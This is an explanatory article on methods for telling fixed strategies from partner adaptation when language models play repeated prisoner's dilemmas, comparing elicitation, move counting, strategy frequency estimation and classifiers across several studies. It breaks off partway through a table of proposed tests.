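# Telling fixed dispositions from adaptation to the partner when language models play repeated games

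## Repeated games, and what disposition and adaptation mean in them

In a repeated game, the same players play several rounds, and each player can see the earlier moves. Economists and biologists have long used such games to study how cooperation arises between parties whose interests partly conflict. Researchers now also have large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, play these games. A script sends the model a prompt containing the rules and a request for a move. After each round, it adds both players' moves to the prompt and sends it again.

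Models often cooperate in these experiments. A model may cooperate because it learned a general habit of doing so in training, because it responds to each of its partner's moves by a fixed rule, or because it infers from the moves so far what sort of partner it has and adjusts its play. These explanations can fit the same moves until the partner changes, after which they lead to different predictions.

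### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the payoffs that Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980, a player gets 3 points for CC, 0 for CD, 5 for DC and 1 for DD, where the first letter is the player's own move. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns at defecting would average 2.5 points each, which is still less than they would get by both cooperating.

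In a repeated game, a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later. This threat matters more when the game is likely to last longer. Many experimenters avoid announcing a last round, since players would have no future cooperation to lose in it. Instead, the game ends after each round with a fixed probability, which Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) write as w in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Other papers give the continuation probability, 1 − w. The expected length is 1/w rounds, so w = 0.01 means 100 rounds on average and w = 1 means a single round.

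Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, or 3/w in expectation. Defecting from the start earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1 − w)/w. Cooperation does at least as well whenever w is no greater than one half. A purely selfish player should therefore cooperate with such a partner if the game has at least an even chance of continuing, so cooperation in a repeated game is weak evidence of goodwill. Mutual defection is also stable, because nothing beats defecting against a partner who always defects. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), who paired people with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Playing Against the Machine*, point out that which of the two outcomes players reach depends on what each expects of the other.

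### The standard strategies

A strategy is a complete plan for the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it generally as a function that takes the history of both players' moves and returns a probability for each action. After ten rounds there are more than a million possible histories, so theorists mostly work with memory-1 strategies, which use only the outcome of the last round. Five numbers describe such a strategy completely: the probability of cooperating in round one, and the probability of cooperating after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. The table gives the usual strategies in the form that Pal and colleagues use.

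| Strategy | How it plays | Round one; after CC, CD, DC, DD |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates, then copies the partner's last move | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but cooperates after a defection with a small probability q | (1; 1, q, 1, q) |
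| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the first defection, then defects for good | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeats its move after a payoff of 3 or 5, changes it after 0 or 1 | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Forgiver | Defects only after CD | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) |

Grim trigger needs a memory of only one round, because the player's own last move shows whether the partner has ever defected. After the partner's first defection the player defects, so every later outcome begins with a D, and the rule prescribes another D after both DC and DD. Defining grim trigger by the last round or by the whole history gives different moves only when the player did not make the moves in its record. This can happen with language models. For example, an experimenter can write into the prompt that the partner defected in round two and that both players have cooperated ever since. The memory-1 version then cooperates,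 while the whole-history version defects.

There are 32 memory-1 strategies if every entry is 0 or 1. *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) lists all 32, then drops seven that play effectively the same way as others on the list.

### What a cooperation rate mixes together

The simplest measure in these experiments is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the model cooperates. A fixed strategy can have different cooperation rates against different partners, so a varying rate does not by itself show learning. The following table gives the average percentage of rounds in which some standard strategies cooperate against three simple partners in a 100-round game. The random partner tosses a fair coin in every round.

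| Strategy | Against always cooperate | Against a random partner | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 100 | 67 | 34 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | about 50 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100 | about 50 | 50 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat goes from full cooperation to almost none, and it learns nothing. In round 90 it answers a defection exactly as it did in round 2. What differs between the three games is how often each outcome comes up. Leaving round one aside, the cooperation rate of any memory-1 player is

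rate = f(CC)·p(CC) + f(CD)·p(CD) + f(DC)·p(DC) + f(DD)·p(DD)

where p is the player's chance of cooperating after an outcome and f is the share of rounds that follow that outcome. Against the random partner, tit-for-tat meets each outcome about a quarter of the time, and the sum comes to one half. Against always defect nearly every round follows DD, and the sum is close to zero. The partner has changed the f terms and left the p terms alone.

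This separates three kinds of behavior that the rate does not distinguish. A player with an unconditional tendency has the same p after every outcome. A player with a fixed reaction rule has values of p that differ between outcomes but do not change during the game. A player that adapts to its partner changes its values of p within one game, in response to evidence about what kind of player the partner is. "Disposition" covers both an unconditional tendency and a fixed reaction rule, provided that the model has the pattern before the game starts and keeps it across partners, prompts and repetitions.

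A player can adapt even if its cooperation rate does not vary from partner to partner. None of the three partners in the table reacts to what the other player does, so the best response to each, meaning the strategy that earns most against it, is to defect every time. A selfish player that identified its partner perfectly would soon defect against all three, and its rates would look like those of always defect. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, earns 3 points a round from the unconditional cooperator when it could earn 5, and researchers call this loss regret.

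The literature does not always separate disposition from adaptation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh et al., 2025) matches the play of several models to four standard strategies. The largest shares for OpenAI's GPT-4o were win-stay lose-shift (34.1%) and always cooperate (26.4%), a profile the paper describes as "adaptive-cooperative". Win-stay lose-shift responds to outcomes, but the five numbers that define it never change, so for the purpose of predicting play against a new partner it is as fixed as always defect.

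### Whether a model with frozen weights can adapt at all

One objection to distinguishing disposition from adaptation is that everything a language model does in a game is disposition. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it plays. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), as in most later experiments, the model receives the rules and the history as text in every round, and the same weights turn that text into a move. The model is then one fixed function from text to action probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a conditional strategy, on one view of the subject, as "a deterministic algorithm defining a kind of player". On that description, even behavior that looks flexible is part of the kind of player the model is.

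Fixed weights do not prevent a model from adapting to its partner. A short program that counts the partner's defections, and changes its play when the count passes a threshold, has fixed code, but its behaviour depends on what the partner has done. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general theory for neural networks. If training exposes a network with memory to many different tasks, the network can come to act as though it were estimating which task it faces. It then adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) adds that, if the network is expressive enough and training fully converges, it becomes the best possible adaptive predictor for the range of tasks in training. It adapts using only its activations (the temporary values a network computes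 as it reads its input).

Whether a model's weights count as frozen depends partly on how its computation is described. Most language models are stacks of transformer blocks. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a block on an input with context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly altered weights in one of its layers. This weakens the objection based on frozen weights. But the equivalence holds for irrelevant context as much as for a record of the partner's moves, so it gives no reason to think that a particular model learns about its partner.

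A model with frozen weights can still adapt to its partner in a repeated game, as Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained a sequence model (a network that reads the game so far and picks the next move) on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against partners whose five memory-1 probabilities they drew at random. The model received no label saying which partner it had, but when tested against specific strategies, it moved to the best response within a single game. Weis and colleagues then froze this model and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to steer the frozen one into cooperating on unequal terms, which they attribute to the frozen agent's readiness to adapt. These were small networks trained for this game on deliberately varied partners, so whether a general-purpose chat model adapts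 has to be tested separately.

The objection does show that the distinction cannot rest on where in the model a behaviour comes from. "In-context learning", the usual name for a change in behaviour that comes from text in the prompt, is too broad to separate disposition from adaptation. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) proposes to apply the term wherever context non-trivially improves later predictions, which includes following an instruction. Copying the partner's last move would presumably qualify too.

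A behavioural definition avoids both problems. A model adapts to its partner if its next move depends on earlier evidence about the partner when the outcome of the last round is held constant. Suppose two histories end in the same outcome, but before that the partner cooperated steadily in one and defected half the time in the other. A player with a fixed memory-1 rule cooperates with the same probability after both. If the probabilities differ, the player's move depends on more than the last round.

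Average response rates cannot show whether a player is adapting or following a fixed rule. Following William Press and Freeman Dyson, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) note in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* that, to a memory-1 player, an opponent with a long memory is equivalent to some memory-1 opponent. For example, suppose a player uses tit-for-tat for 50 rounds against the random partner, concludes that the partner is not worth cooperating with, and defects for the remaining 50. Over the whole game it cooperates in about 25% of rounds. It always cooperates after CC, never after CD or DD, and about a third of the time after DC. The fixed rule (1; 1, 0, 1/3, 0) has the same averages and also cooperates with the random partner about 25% of the time. The difference is visible only when the game is split into halves. After DC, the adaptive player always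 cooperates in the first half and never in the second, while the fixed rule cooperates a third of the time in both.

Splitting a game by time introduces its own confounder, because a model's play may drift as the prompt grows. Pal and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, mention a Llama 2 model that began cooperating unconditionally after round 50 of a 100-round game, even though its partner always defected and so gave it reason not to cooperate. A sound comparison therefore matches histories on the round number and, as far as possible, on the model's own earlier moves, so that only the partner's moves differ.

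The definition is also easy to meet, even for a fixed rule. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, depends on the round before last. Pal and colleagues gave five models the outcomes of two rounds instead of one. After a round of mutual cooperation, four of the models always cooperated, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 defected if the partner had exploited it in the round before that. Its choice depended on earlier evidence, but a fixed rule with a two-round memory fully explains it. Evidence of adaptation is persuasive when two histories match in the last several rounds and differ only in earlier ones, and the model's play changes between them in a way that suits the partner it has.

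### Why self-play often cannot decide

In many studies, the model plays against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Self-play takes few resources and suits questions about how a population of identical agents would fare, but it is often useless for telling the three explanations apart.

Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver all cooperate in round one and after CC. When any two of them play each other, they cooperate in every round, so their games use only two of the five probabilities. Eight of the 32 deterministic memory-1 strategies cooperate in both situations, and no amount of data from such games can separate them. An adaptive player that has so far seen only cooperation may well produce the same record. Two copies of a fully deterministic model with mirrored prompts always make the same move, so CD and DC never occur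 and researchers cannot observe what the model does after a partner exploits it.

When two players follow the same rule, a single mistaken defection by one of them can show which of several rules they are using. Two unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players fall into alternating defections, two grim-trigger players never cooperate again, and two players using win-stay lose-shift both defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

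Pal and colleagues found that models with different strategies can produce the same record of full cooperation. They asked five models separately for their move after each possible outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 answered as Forgiver and GPT-4o as grim trigger. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to generous tit-for-tat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was near win-stay lose-shift, and OpenAI's GPT-5 fell somewhere between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver. The same models then played actual games, described in the prompt as lasting "at least 10 rounds", in all 15 possible pairings. Every model cooperated in every round. Ten of those pairings were cross-play between different models, so pairing a model with a different model instead of a copy of itself does not reveal its strategy if the other model also cooperates.

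People defect more often, and an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos indicates how much information their defections supply. Between March and June 2026, they had 234 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. Only rounds that follow a defection in the same game can distinguish the candidate strategies. These made up 46.5% of rounds when participants could not chat with the model and about 16% when they could. Without chat, a statistical fit assigned GPT-5.2 a 90% share of tit-for-tat. With chat before the first round, the fit gave 47% tit-for-tat and 43% grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the shift to the different histories the model met rather than to a change in its strategy, which is the sensible interpretation when so few rounds can distinguish the strategies.

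A defection in the record is necessary but may not be sufficient. In 2023, Akata and colleagues matched GPT-4 with a scripted partner (a simple program with a known rule) that defected in round one and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 never cooperated again. This looks like grim trigger, and it rules out always cooperate and tit-for-tat. But a player who had decided from one defection that the partner was untrustworthy would make the same moves. So would a player who understood the partner perfectly, because the partner kept cooperating whatever happened to it, which made permanent defection the best response. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the partner's earlier moves while keeping the latest outcome the same, then check whether the model's next move changes and whether the change suits this partner.

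## Measuring how a model responds to its partner's last move

An experimenter measures a memory-1 strategy by estimating its five probabilities, and there are three main ways to do this. The experimenter can describe each situation to the model and ask for its move, count the model's moves in games it has played, or calculate which of a list of standard strategies best fits those moves. These methods need different amounts of data and rely on different assumptions. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the first two methods have produced opposite results.

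### Asking for each move separately

In work published in January 2026, Pal and colleagues wrote each of the five situations into a prompt. They labelled the two moves L and R, avoided the words "cooperate" and "defect", and included the payoffs and the outcome of one previous round. Models were told to answer with a single letter and no explanation. Each prompt was sent 50 times, so measuring a model's complete rule took 250 calls. Four of the models ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort instead. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

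| Model | Round one | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest standard strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

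All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differ mainly in what they do after a defection, and none of them defected in their open-ended games against one another. Direct questions can easily test how a model would respond to defection, but nobody has checked the answers against actual play, and the model would not bring about some of the situations itself. For example, GPT-4o opened with cooperation every time, but the DC prompt described a round in which it had just defected against a cooperating partner.

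The 50 repetitions also all used one exact prompt, so the confidence intervals don't account for how answers might change if it were reworded. The 95% interval runs from 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50, and from 16% to 40% for Llama's 13 out of 50. L always stood for cooperation and always came first, so a model that preferred that letter, or the first option, would have looked cooperative. A single-round version of the prompt with the same letters provides a partial check. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never chose L in it, and Gemini chose it 8 times in 50, so none of them simply favors L. Llama chose L all 50 times, so the check doesn't rule out such a preference in its case.

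### Whether the elicited rules follow the incentives

Pal and colleagues then tested whether the models' response rules would change when the game did. First they added a sentence giving the probability w (0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5) that the game ends after each round. A player who cares about points should become less forgiving as w rises.

GPT-5 behaved roughly in this way. After exploiting its partner, it returned to cooperation 43 times in 50 at w = 0.01 and 9 times in 50 at w = 0.5. After mutual defection, the count fell from 50 to 32. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with cooperation less often as w rose, but the size of the change is uncertain because the supplement contains two conflicting sets of counts for Gemini and GPT-4o.

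Claude Sonnet 4 answered as Forgiver would at every value of w, even where Forgiver is easy to exploit. Against a partner who always defects, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the partner earns 5, 1, 5, 1. This averages 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, which is an advantage whenever the game might end. At w = 0.5, the defecting partner can expect about 7.3 points in total, compared with 6 from cooperating every round.

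Llama's rule was close to generous tit-for-tat when the prompt gave no stopping probability. With w = 0.01, it answered as grim trigger would, and it did the same at higher values except for two cooperative answers. The incentive cannot explain the switch to grim trigger, because a game that lasts 100 rounds on average gives a player at least as much reason to forgive as one that lasts "several rounds". The added sentence itself probably changed the answers.

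In another set of prompts, the payoffs were 10 for CC, 0 for CD, 10 + x for DC and x for DD, with x running from 0 to 10. Defecting therefore earns a player x more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. As x rose from 0 to 9, Gemini's cooperative openings fell from 50 to 5. GPT-4o moved from win-stay lose-shift to grim trigger, with most of the change between x = 1 and x = 2. Claude Sonnet 4 remained Forgiver up to x = 9 and switched to tit-for-tat only at x = 10, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same payoff. How often Llama cooperated after being exploited showed no clear trend. It did so 50 times out of 50 at x = 0, 13 at x = 2, 30 at x = 3, 5 at x = 5 and 47 at x = 10.

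These tests measure how a model's rule depends on the description of the game. A model could choose a different rule for every payoff table and still apply it mechanically to every partner, so responding to incentives is not evidence of adapting to the partner. When a model keeps the same rule even though following it now lowers its payoff, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, a habit from training is a more natural explanation than a calculation about the game.

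### What a second round of history changes

When Pal and colleagues showed the models two past rounds instead of one, some models' answers changed so much that the one-round rule no longer predicted them. In the one-round version, GPT-5 never cooperated after being exploited. With two rounds shown, it cooperated after being exploited 46 times in 50 if it had exploited the partner in the round before, and never if both had cooperated in that round. In the first case, it seems to have treated the partner's defection as a fair response to its own.

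The change from one round of history to two matters most for Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose its partner defects twice and then always cooperates. Under the one-round rule, Claude defects once, cooperates after the round of mutual defection, and keeps cooperating from then on. Under the two-round answers, it defects after CD and again after CD followed by DD. It then keeps defecting even though its partner now always cooperates, because it never cooperated after DD followed by DC or after two rounds of DC.

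Llama was again the least stable. After its partner defected, it cooperated 13 times in 50 when the prompt reported only "the previous round", 3 times when that round was the first of the game, and 38 times when a round of mutual cooperation had come before it. In all three prompts the partner had just exploited Llama, but an experimenter who used only one of them would have called Llama fairly unforgiving, almost completely unforgiving or generous, depending on the prompt.

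### Counting responses in games already played

An experimenter can measure how a model responds to its partner's last move without asking hypothetical questions, by letting the model play, sorting the rounds by what happened in the round before, and calculating the share of cooperative moves in each group. The largest study of this kind, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which he classed as cooperation games. The models saw the full history, knew the number of rounds, and chose between moves labelled with neutral letters, which were redrawn for each game. All ran at temperature 1, so their answers were sampled according to the probabilities the model assigned.

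Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and how often it cooperated after its partner defected, then grouped the models by thresholds on these two rates. The table below gives some of the results, in percent.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Rounds behind each rate | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 469 and 179 | Strict reciprocator |
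| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 3,066 and 1,875 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 368 and 181 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 417 and 195 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 2,225 and 1,726 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 472 and 248 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 430 and 380 | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 1,157 and 1,957 | Anti-reciprocator |
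| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1,043 and 2,359 | Unconditional defector |

Claude Opus 4.6's play depended heavily on its partner's last move, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless, and this difference is too large to be sampling error. The evidence for separating grudge-holders from strict reciprocators is much weaker. A grudge-holder must cooperate in fewer than 3% of rounds after a defection, and a strict reciprocator in fewer than 10%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 2.8% of these rounds (about 5 of 181) and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5% (about 8 of 179). Their confidence intervals, roughly 1% to 6% and 2% to 9%, largely overlap. GPT-4.1 also meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

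The two rates are not enough to establish the strategies that the group names suggest. Affonso likens the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but both strategies always defect after the partner defects. They differ after DC, when the model has defected and its partner has cooperated, because only tit-for-tat then cooperates. Over ten rounds against a partner who chooses each move by a fair coin toss, tit-for-tat would cooperate 100% of the time after the partner cooperates and grim trigger about 22%, while both would cooperate 0% of the time after the partner defects. The grudge-holder threshold does not use the rate after cooperation, the only one that differs. Even a low rate there would not establish grim trigger, because the rate also falls when a model defects in a last round it knows is coming. Measuring cooperation separately after each of the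 four possible outcomes of a round would remove most of the ambiguity.

The number of games behind these rates is somewhat uncertain because the paper's totals disagree. Affonso describes two designs. In the first, sixteen mostly smaller models played one another and scripted partners for a stated 54,560 trials. In the second, nine frontier models played only scripted partners, for about 3,300 trials. These add up to nearly 58,000, but the paper reports 51,906, which is exactly the sum of the trial counts listed for each model. By those counts, the frontier models played 3,937 trials, more than planned, and the smaller models played 47,969, about 12% fewer than planned. Unreadable answers cannot explain the gap, since Affonso puts them below 1%.

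The shortfall is larger in the cooperation games, which are the relevant ones here. A smaller model that met 16 opponents five times in each of the ten cooperation games would have played 800 games, not counting those against scripted partners, but the listed counts range from 262 to 616. Because each rate pools all opponents and games, the missing games would shift the rates if they were concentrated among certain opponents or certain games, but would have little effect if they were missing at random.

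### Fitting a list of standard strategies

A third method, which economists call strategy frequency estimation, starts from complete strategies and measures how well each one explains a record of play. Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced it in 2011 for experiments with people, and Anwar and Georgalos used it for both the people and the GPT-5.2 partners in their experiment. They considered always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and T2, which responds to a defection by defecting for two rounds and then returns to cooperation.

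No real player follows a simple rule perfectly, so the method assumes that a player departs from its strategy in any round with a small probability γ. If a record has n rounds and strategy k predicts m of the moves correctly, then

P(record | k) = (1 − γ)^m · γ^(n − m)

The method also allows different records to come from different strategies. Writing π(k) for the share of strategy k, the analyst looks for the shares and the γ that maximize

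Σ over records of ln [ Σ over k of π(k) · P(record | k) ]

with the shares adding up to one.

Suppose that in a four-round game the partner plays C, D, C, C and the model plays C, C, D, C. Tit-for-tat predicts all four of the model's moves. Always cooperate misses the defection in round three. Grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and T2 all predict another defection in round four, when the model cooperates. Always defect is right only in round three. With γ = 0.03, the probability of the model's moves is 0.885 under tit-for-tat, 0.027 under each of the four strategies that miss once, and 0.00003 under always defect. If all six strategies were equally likely beforehand, tit-for-tat would now have a probability of about 89%.

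Suppose both players cooperate in all four rounds. Five of the six strategies would produce this record with the same probability, 0.885, so each ends up with a posterior probability of 20%. More games of this kind would not help tell these five apart.

Tit-for-tat best describes GPT-5.2 in all three conditions it played. Without chat, Anwar and Georgalos estimated shares of 90% for tit-for-tat, 8% for grim trigger and 2% for T2. The error rate was 3%, compared with 16.5% for the human participants in the same games, so the list of strategies fits the model much better than it fits people. When people could chat before every round, the estimated shares were 64% tit-for-tat, 23% always cooperate and 12% win-stay lose-shift.

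A strategy's share is hard to interpret for a single model. Among human participants, a 40% share for "always defect" can mean that about four in ten people play that way. But every game used the same model, GPT-5.2, started afresh, so a mixture could come from randomness in its choices, a rule that is not on the list, or records that fit several strategies. Anwar and Georgalos favor the last explanation for the differences between conditions and warn that few rounds followed a defection when people could chat. Such rounds became rarer as the experiment went on, and even without chat they made up only a third of the rounds in the last three games.

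Rounds after a defection distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger only if the partner defects and later cooperates again. Without chat, an estimated 40% of participants played always defect, and against them the two strategies make identical moves. Both strategies keep defecting for as long as the partner does, which also limits what an analyst can infer from the length of GPT-5.2's punishments, which averaged 2.4 rounds without chat.

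When Pal and colleagues asked GPT-5 for its move after mutual defection, it cooperated all 50 times. GPT-5.2 cannot have done this often in games without chat, because tit-for-tat predicts defection after mutual defection, and its predictions were wrong only 3% of the time. The two studies used different model versions, payoffs and prompts, so any of these could explain the difference.

### Training a program to recognize strategies

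A classifier can also identify how a player responds, without an explicit formula. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh and colleagues simulated games by players using always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, some with a 5% error rate. They trained several classifiers to identify the strategy from the sequence of outcomes. The best, a neural network that reads sequences step by step, was right about 94% of the time on the noisy games. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the cases in which it assigned one label a probability above 0.9.

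The 94% applies to players who use one of the four strategies. A player who uses a different strategy still receives one of the four labels, and which one depends on the partner. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger cooperates once and then defects, as tit-for-tat would. If the partner defects only in round two, grim trigger cooperates twice and then defects for the rest of the game, as win-stay lose-shift would. The 0.9 threshold does not exclude these wrong labels, because they fit every move. This could affect the finding that GPT-4o's most common label was win-stay lose-shift, because GPT-4o gave grim trigger as its rule when asked directly, and grim trigger was not one of the four strategies.

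Filtering by confidence also limits the published percentages to games that resemble one of the four strategies. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes hybrid strategies. Because one game can match several strategies, they used fixed rules to add every label that fits. A game of unbroken cooperation can count toward always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift at once.

The results by language suggest that such choices matter. In the main text, the always-defect strategy is most common in games played in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In the appendix, it is most common in English, and Vietnamese has the most unconditional cooperation. According to the main text, the appendix uses only the classifier's labels, so the labels added in the main text may explain the difference, but the paper does not discuss it.

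### Why two studies disagree about Llama 3.3

In the baseline prompts of Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated at least 98% of the time after its partner cooperated. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% of the time after its partner defected. Affonso describes this as rewarding partners for defecting and suggests that it may come from contrarian reasoning or from the model's training.

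A different mix of histories cannot explain the gap. Llama's elicited chance of cooperating was 100% after CC and 98% after DC, so its rate after a partner's cooperation would be between 98% and 100% however often each outcome occurred. When the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, Llama's answer was grim trigger. That strategy could produce a rate as low as 14% after cooperation, but its rate after a defection would be close to zero instead of 22%. The announced length of the game is not enough to explain the gap either. When Pal and colleagues told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, Llama cooperated in every round against every partner.

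Much of the disagreement is already present in round one, before the partner has moved. Llama cooperated in about 689 rounds across Affonso's 346 ten-round games, or 19.9% of the total. The two conditional rates account for about 600 of these, all in rounds two to ten. The other 89 or so must be first rounds, so Llama opened with cooperation in about a quarter of the games. In the direct questions, it opened with cooperation all 50 times. How Llama reacts to its partner therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement.

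Several differences between the experiments could affect an opening move. Pal and colleagues always used L for cooperation and listed it first, and Llama chose L even in the single-round game, where R always earns more. Affonso varied the letters and their order, which would cancel out a preference for a particular letter or position. Pal and colleagues also prohibited any explanation, whereas Affonso collected the text models wrote while deciding. Writing out the payoffs may lead a model to identify defection as the choice that always earns more in a single round. Temperature probably matters less. Fifty cooperative answers at temperature 0 show only that cooperation was the more probable answer, so the rate at temperature 1 might be well below 100% but should not fall below half.

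The reversal between 14.3% and 22.2% may not be a response to the partner. Suppose a model cooperates in 10% of rounds in one game and 30% in another, whatever its partner does, and that its partners cooperate in 80% of rounds in the first game and 20% in the second. If both games are equally long, the model's pooled cooperation rates are 14% after the partner cooperates and 26% after the partner defects. The model appears to cooperate more in response to defection, although its partner's moves had no effect on it in either game.

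Affonso pooled different games, but the spread of the results makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. Llama's cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points across games. A player who cooperated at random, with a 20% probability in each round, would show 12.6 points from chance alone. Llama cooperated about twice in ten rounds, more regularly than chance would produce, which suggests a pattern in its own moves more than a reaction to different games or partners.

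The letters that label the options are another possible cause. In the supplement, Affonso writes that cooperation might be option J in one round and option F in the next, while the methods section mentions only that the order of the options changed. If the letters changed meaning during a game, a model that copied its partner's last letter would often make the opposite move to its partner's. This would make a reciprocal strategy look weaker, though random changes should not make it look reversed.

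An experimenter could settle much of this by testing only round one, which requires no history or partner. They could start with the prompt used by Pal and colleagues, randomize the letters, then allow an explanation, then raise the temperature, and see which change lowers Llama's cooperation. Until someone runs this test, we can't safely describe the model as playing generous tit-for-tat or as anti-reciprocal.

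### Choosing a method

Direct questions are the best first step when defections are rare, because they give the same number of answers for each of the five situations. They also require little output, since each answer is one letter. The experimenter should randomize the letters and try several wordings, because a single sentence greatly changed Llama's rule. Adding a goal, such as an instruction to think about winning, changes most models' rules even more.

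Counting moves is better for measuring what a model does in real games with a full history. It requires partners who defect and then return to cooperation, which scripted partners can do on schedule. The cost is moderate. Affonso spent $1,950 on the whole study, with each game costing about 15 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and half a cent for the cheapest models. Researchers should report rates separately for each game and each of the four outcomes, with round one on its own.

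Strategy frequency estimation suits data from many short games, where no single game has enough rounds to estimate five probabilities. Its accuracy depends on the list of candidate strategies, and a high estimated error rate can indicate that the list is poor. A classifier also depends on its list but provides no such indication, so there is little reason to prefer it for games this simple.

The methods are most useful together. An experimenter can take the rule a model gives when asked, predict from it how the model will play against a scripted partner, and then run those games to check. If the play doesn't match, either the wording of the questions matters or the model uses more of the history than the questions contained.

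### Why a one-round prompt cannot reveal learning

The test for adaptation compares a model's responses to two histories that end in the same outcome. If the prompt reports only the last round, both histories produce the same text, so the model gives the same distribution of answers to each, whether it learns well or follows a fixed rule. The result is always five numbers that look like a memory-1 strategy.

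One round also gives the model little evidence about its partner. Suppose the partner either always cooperates or tosses a fair coin each round. One cooperative move favors the first possibility by 2 to 1, two moves favor it by 4 to 1, and ten by 1,024 to 1. A model that would exploit a partner it was sure always cooperates might therefore reasonably cooperate in both the one-round and two-round versions of the test. Even a long record of mutual cooperation can't show whether the partner cooperates unconditionally or plays tit-for-tat. To find out, the model has to defect at least once.

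Actual games do give the model a full history, but averaging over the games can hide how the model used it. The player in the earlier example uses tit-for-tat for 50 rounds against a random partner, then gives up and always defects. Tit-for-tat and always defect each predict about 75 of the 100 moves correctly. Strategy frequency estimation would treat this player as having a fixed strategy and making many mistakes. The timing of those mistakes is the evidence of learning. If the fixed strategy is assumed to be tit-for-tat, nearly all of them fall in the second half.

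## Testing whether a model learns about its partner

Detecting learning requires long histories and partners who call for different replies. The table lists four kinds of test that meet these conditions, with the result each would produce for a player with a fixed memory-1 rule and for a player that learns.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Fixed memory-1 rule | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Runs long games against several scripted partners and counts the points lost | The loss per round settles at a level that depends on the partner | The loss per round falls toward zero against every partner |
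| Switching partner | Replaces one scripted partner with another in mid-game | The reply depends on the latest outcome only, however long the first phase lasted | The reply also depends on how much the player saw of the first partner |
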